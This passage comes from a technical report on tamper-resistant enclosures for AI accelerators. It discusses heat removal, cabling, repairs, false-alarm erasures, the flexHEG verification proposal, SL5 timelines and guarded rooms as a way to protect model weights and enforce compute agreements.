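The SRX1 consists of ENFORCER R1 blades, according to CybersecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER SRX1*, a directory entry based on the maker's claims. Each blade's outer metal box is the module boundary. It contains a second metal box, which is completely wrapped in a tamper-sensitive membrane and holds an ordinary computer. A separate microcontroller holds the keys. Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) explains that this microcontroller constantly sends a random signal across the membrane and checks the result. A break in the membrane changes the result, and the microcontroller then erases the keys.

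The computer can be one of several small server boards, the largest of which appear from their model names to have 16 processor cores. The permitted parts allow a total of at most 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of storage, and they include no GPU.

A 70 GB language model would fit in that memory but would run slowly. The computer normally has to read all the weights to produce each token (a word or part of one). Assuming it reads 80 GB a second, this takes almost a second. An NVIDIA H100, which reads 3 TB a second, would take 23 milliseconds.

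HashiCorp calls the SRX1 a "Level 4 certified cloud-ready server", but switching on the computer inside the blade permanently invalidates the blade's certificate. Private Machines excluded that computer from the FIPS 140-2 requirements. When the computer is switched on, a status light turns blue and the microcontroller erases most of its keys. The membrane presumably keeps working, so the buyer still gets the physical protection.

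The newer ENFORCER R2 can run ordinary operating systems and applications inside its boundary, according to CybersecTools' *Private Machines Inc*. If the R2 is certified, a buyer should check whether the certificate covers the computer this time.

### Getting the heat out

All of the R1's interfaces are pins on two ribbon cables, so neither air nor liquid seems to cross the boundary, and the heat presumably leaves through the metal walls. In fairly still air, a surface sheds roughly 10 watts per square meter for every degree it is warmer than the room. A box with one square meter of surface, 30 degrees warmer than the room, sheds about 300 watts. That is enough for a small server board but not for an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne gave 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200 in April 2025, and later chips may well produce more heat.

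Heat removal is an old problem for makers of these enclosures. Sion (2018), in *Anti-tamper System*, a patent application from Private Machines, named it as one reason why protected computers had stayed small, expensive and rare. He put the price of an IBM 4765 card at about $9,250.

An accelerator's enclosure can run between the chip and its cooling plate, or it can contain both. The first option needs a very thin layer that conducts heat very well. If the chip gives off its 1,200 watts through 16 square centimeters, a plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter-kelvin, would make the chip 375 °C hotter than the plate. A material that conducts 25 times better would reduce the difference to 15 °C, which might be tolerable, but the layer would also have to contain working sensors.

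If the cooling plate is inside the enclosure, coolant has to cross the boundary. Water that warms by 10°C must flow at 1.7 liters a minute to carry away 1,200 watts. At 2 meters a second, that flow needs a supply pipe and a return pipe, each with an inner diameter of about 4 mm. Each pipe is therefore an opening about 14 times as wide as the 0.3 mm hole that the two-layer mesh described earlier is certain to detect.

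Petrie and Aarne suggest two solutions. The pipe could contain a protective layer that lets liquid through but stops a tool. Alternatively, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to the building's coolant through a heat exchanger at the boundary. The second design has no open path into the enclosure, but it needs a pump inside, where it would be hard to replace. For air cooling, they propose a metalized foam with no straight path through it, and a radio sensor that would monitor the foam's exact shape.

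### Cables through the envelope

The R1 needs only two ribbon cables because its validated services use a serial port. An H100 exchanges 900 GB a second with neighboring accelerators. That takes 72 pairs of wires at 100 gigabits a second each, and all of them have to cross the boundary if each accelerator has its own enclosure. A manufacturer could lead the wires out through a bend between two layers of mesh, as IBM did with the flat cable of the 4758, but signals this fast weaken in long or sharply bent cables.

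The accelerators also have to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, since an attacker could otherwise read the weights on the cable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte. For an H100, encrypting the traffic to neighboring accelerators would use about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting the 128 GB a second to the wider network would use about 0.5%. The actual overhead can be higher, as the training benchmark by Asad and Grunseid showed. Dedicated circuits could reduce it, because they can do most of the AES computation before the data arrives.

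### Repairs without opening the box

Staff can't open a conventional HSM enclosure without triggering the erasure, which is acceptable for a card that seldom fails. Accelerators fail more often. If each has a 2% annual chance of failing, an enclosure with one accelerator has about a 10% chance of a failure within five years. With 72 accelerators, at least one failure in that time is practically certain, and the expected number is about seven.

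One option is to include spare accelerators. If the operator plans on only 60 of the 72 accelerators working, the enclosure has a 98% chance of lasting five years. The spares make up a sixth of the accelerators and don't help if a pump or power supply fails. Petrie and Aarne add that spares are simpler to use where all accelerators connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack. Google's TPUs connect in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes of others.

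Sion proposes an enclosure that authorized people can open:

1. A technician sends the enclosure a request to replace a part.
2. The enclosure generates a random number.
3. Someone with the necessary authority signs a replacement order that contains this number.
4. The enclosure checks the signature, erases at least some of its data and switches off some or all of its tamper protection.
5. The technician swaps the part, and the enclosure resumes its protection.

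The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old order. The weak point is the signing key, because a thief who has it can open every enclosure that accepts it. A quorum of custodians should therefore control this key, but they can't meet for each of the five or six failures a day in the example cluster. Sending failed units to a guarded workshop and opening them in batches would be more practical. The operator would also need a way to confirm that nobody had added anything to an enclosure while it was open.

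### Erasing weights, and erasing them by mistake

An HSM only has to erase a small memory chip, while an accelerator holds the model weights in readable form. Overwriting an H100's 80 GB of memory at 3 TB a second takes at least 27 milliseconds and requires a working chip. Cutting the power is simpler, but the memory can keep its contents for a while, especially when cold. Encrypting the accelerator's memory would be better because the tamper circuit would only need to erase the key, but as noted earlier, sources disagree on whether even the B200 encrypts its memory.

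A false-alarm rate that would be excellent for a single HSM would still cause frequent erasures across many enclosures. If each enclosure has a false alarm once in 100 years on average, about 1,000 out of 100,000 would erase themselves each year, or nearly three a day. At the four readings a second assumed earlier, even that rate allows each enclosure only one error in 12.6 billion readings.

If a false alarm only erases data, the operator loses some computing time and has to inspect the unit. If it also destroys the chip, replacing 1,000 accelerators a year at an assumed $40,000 each would cost $40 million. In either case, training jobs would stop more often. With one enclosure per accelerator, the example cluster of 80,000 would have about two false alarms a day in addition to its ordinary failures.

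Larger enclosures reduce the number of interruptions but not the number of accelerators affected. With 72 accelerators in each, 100,000 accelerators need 1,389 enclosures, which would have about 14 false alarms a year at the same rate per enclosure. Each alarm would disable 72 accelerators, so the yearly total would still be about 1,000. The rate would probably be higher, though, because a larger enclosure has more to monitor. A rack has about 9 square meters of surface, and one layer of the fine mesh described earlier would contain roughly 30 km of track.

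False alarms may also occur in many enclosures at once. If a coolant pump stops, every enclosure on that circuit soon overheats. For accelerators, shutting down is therefore a safer response to heat than erasing. Otherwise, a broken pump could wipe or destroy a whole row of racks.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

The size of the enclosure determines how severe each of these problems is. The table assumes 1,200 watts of heat and a 2% yearly failure rate per accelerator, with four accelerators in a tray and 72 in a rack. Processors and switches add more heat, which the table does not include.

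| Boundary around | Heat from accelerators | Width of each coolant pipe | Links to encrypt | Chance of a failed accelerator in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.2 kW | None, if the layer is under the cooling plate | All that leave the chip | 10% |
| Board with one accelerator | 1.2 kW | 4 mm | All that leave the board | 10% |
| Tray | 4.8 kW | 9 mm | Those to other trays | 33% |
| Rack | 86 kW | 36 mm | Those to other racks | Over 99% |

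A chip-sized enclosure leaves an attacker the least space to work in. Petrie and Aarne expect that reaching the circuits would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire a chip at microscopic scale. The chip's manufacturer could also add the enclosure before anyone has a chance to alter the chip in transit, but realistically no one else could build it.

Another company could make an enclosure for a tray or a rack, because these have standard dimensions and the enclosure doesn't have to fit a particular chip so closely. However, a larger enclosure has more surface to defend, and an attacker who gets through it reaches several accelerators at once.

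The tray looks like the most practical starting point because staff could swap a failed tray for another without opening either. But if they discarded every tray with a failed accelerator, they would throw away about 8% of the accelerators each year instead of 2%, so the guarded workshop would still be worthwhile. A tray enclosure could also be combined with a second barrier around the chip, which Petrie and Aarne recommend as defense in depth.

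### The flexHEG proposal

The enclosure, which so far has served the owner of the weights, could also let developers or governments prove to each other how they use their accelerators. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed this use in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, under the name flexHEG, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". In a typical case, two states agree to cap the computation used to train any model, but neither wants to show the other its code.

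Each accelerator would share a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small and openly documented chip that can monitor what goes in and out. This processor would measure the accelerator's work, compare it with the agreed rule and sign a statement such as "this model took less computation than the limit". The other state would learn that the statement is true but not how the model works.

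The guarantee processor needs data that the accelerator's owner can't falsify. Petrie and Aarne favor placing the processor directly on the path that all data must take, for instance by replacing the card that connects the accelerator to the network. The processor could also repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing blocks, so a processor with 1/192 of the chip's computing power could check one block at a time. If the owner falsified the work of a single block throughout, 1,000 checks of randomly chosen blocks would have a 99.5% chance of detecting it.

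Both sides also have to trust the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing randomly chosen chips with it. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and use the majority output, so that a back door in one processor can't change the result.

The same hardware could protect model weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule under which weights leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, which only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt. A developer could then let a customer run a model without giving the customer or its data center a usable copy. This resembles the attested key release described earlier, but adds a physical barrier that today's server processors lack.

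### Tamper evidence or tamper response

For verification alone, tamper evidence may be enough. A state that wants to cheat on a large training run has to tamper with many accelerators, and inspectors only have to find one. If the state has altered 1% of its accelerators, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. A tamper-evident enclosure is also simpler, since it probably needs neither a battery nor an erasing circuit, and a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than the loss of a chip.

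The calculation depends on inspectors recognizing enclosures that have been opened. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people could defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without being noticed. They suggest combining seals with the cameras that data centers usually already have.

Enforcement is different because the cheat may not care about getting caught. If a state leaves the agreement and openly breaks the enclosures, the broken seals only confirm what everyone knows. To keep the limit in force, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

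- **Capacitors** that discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits. A manufacturer could add these to existing accelerators.
- **Antifuses**, tiny links in the chip that a high voltage closes permanently. The chip's designers have to include them from the start.
- **Nanothermite**, a reactive powder on the chip's surface that a small electrical pulse ignites. This is the most experimental of the three.

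A cover that produces its own key, like the one described earlier, needs no battery but is less suitable here. To disable the accelerator, it would have to encrypt something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. An attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it to unlock all the other accelerators.

An enemy who could remotely trigger a built-in method of destruction might disable a country's accelerators at once. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper sensors and their response separate from the guarantee processor, with no connection that would allow a remote trigger. Another part of their proposal is harder to protect this way. The guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so, and whoever signs the updates could then stop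 the accelerators by withholding them.

An AI developer who wants enclosures to prevent weight theft needs tamper response, as enforcement does. A thief needs only one server that holds the whole model, and finding evidence of tampering the next day doesn't recover the weights. But erasing the data is enough to prevent theft, so the chip can survive a false alarm.

### The SL5 draft and the state of development

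The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires tamper protection around accelerators but specifies no mechanism or FIPS Level. One operator might wrap every tray in mesh and another put locks and switches on the racks, and both could perhaps claim to comply. An auditor would need clearer criteria, such as how long the protection must hold and what it must do when it fails.

The task force aims to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Estimates by Petrie and Aarne suggest that the accelerators will be late. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs, and the new accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI work. If manufacturers had begun in October 2026, the replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Enclosures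 that fit existing trays or racks could arrive sooner.

Public work on flexHEG is at an early stage. The 2025 reports, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which can help identify the type of workload. The prototype tests this measurement, not the enclosure. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, and the task force plans to publish a roadmap, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

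Cost could decide whether anyone builds such an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from leadership. For a $40,000 accelerator, 1% to 2% is $400 to $800. Sion gave a price of $9,250 for an IBM card, which is 23% of the accelerator's price, but that figure includes the card's own electronics and reflects small production runs.

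### Making the room the enclosure

An operator can also treat the whole room as the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne mention as the extreme case of a large boundary. Cooling pipes and cables then pass through a wall instead of a mesh, staff can repair the machines, and a false alarm summons a guard without erasing anything.

Guards add little to the cost of a large cluster. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, or $500,000 a year at an assumed $100,000 each. Ten posts would cost $5 million a year, compared with $1.4 billion for the example cluster's 80,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. Construction and vetting would cost extra. A single rack of 72 accelerators costs about $1.3 million a year at the same rate, so even one post would add about 40%. Enclosures therefore make more sense at small sites, if someone produces them at a reasonable price.

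Over five years, ten guard posts cost $25 million. Enclosures for all 80,000 accelerators would cost $32 million to $64 million if they met the target of 1% to 2%. These sums are close enough that the operator of a large site shouldn't choose on price alone, particularly since the HSMs need a guarded room anyway.

The room's main weakness is the people who work in it. A root key may have five custodians, but a large cluster needs many more technicians. If there are 30, and each independently has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, as the quorum calculations assumed, there is a 45% chance that at least two of them are. Even if the pairs change every day, two particular technicians will work together about once every 29 days on average. They will then be alone with servers whose ordinary cases have no tamper-detecting mesh.

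Cheaper sensors can make such an attack harder. A switch on each rack door and server lid could make the key service suspend the host and stop its jobs until a different pair has inspected it. Cameras and numbered seals would help that pair see what happened. Since a false alarm stops only one host for a short time, the operator can use sensitive settings. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly signal that all is well, so that staff can investigate any that stop signaling.

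These measures are much weaker where somebody else controls the guards and cameras, as may happen at the rented and foreign sites discussed earlier. In an agreement between states, the operator of the room is the party the other side wants to check. A guarded room there can't replace an enclosure that works without the operator's cooperation.
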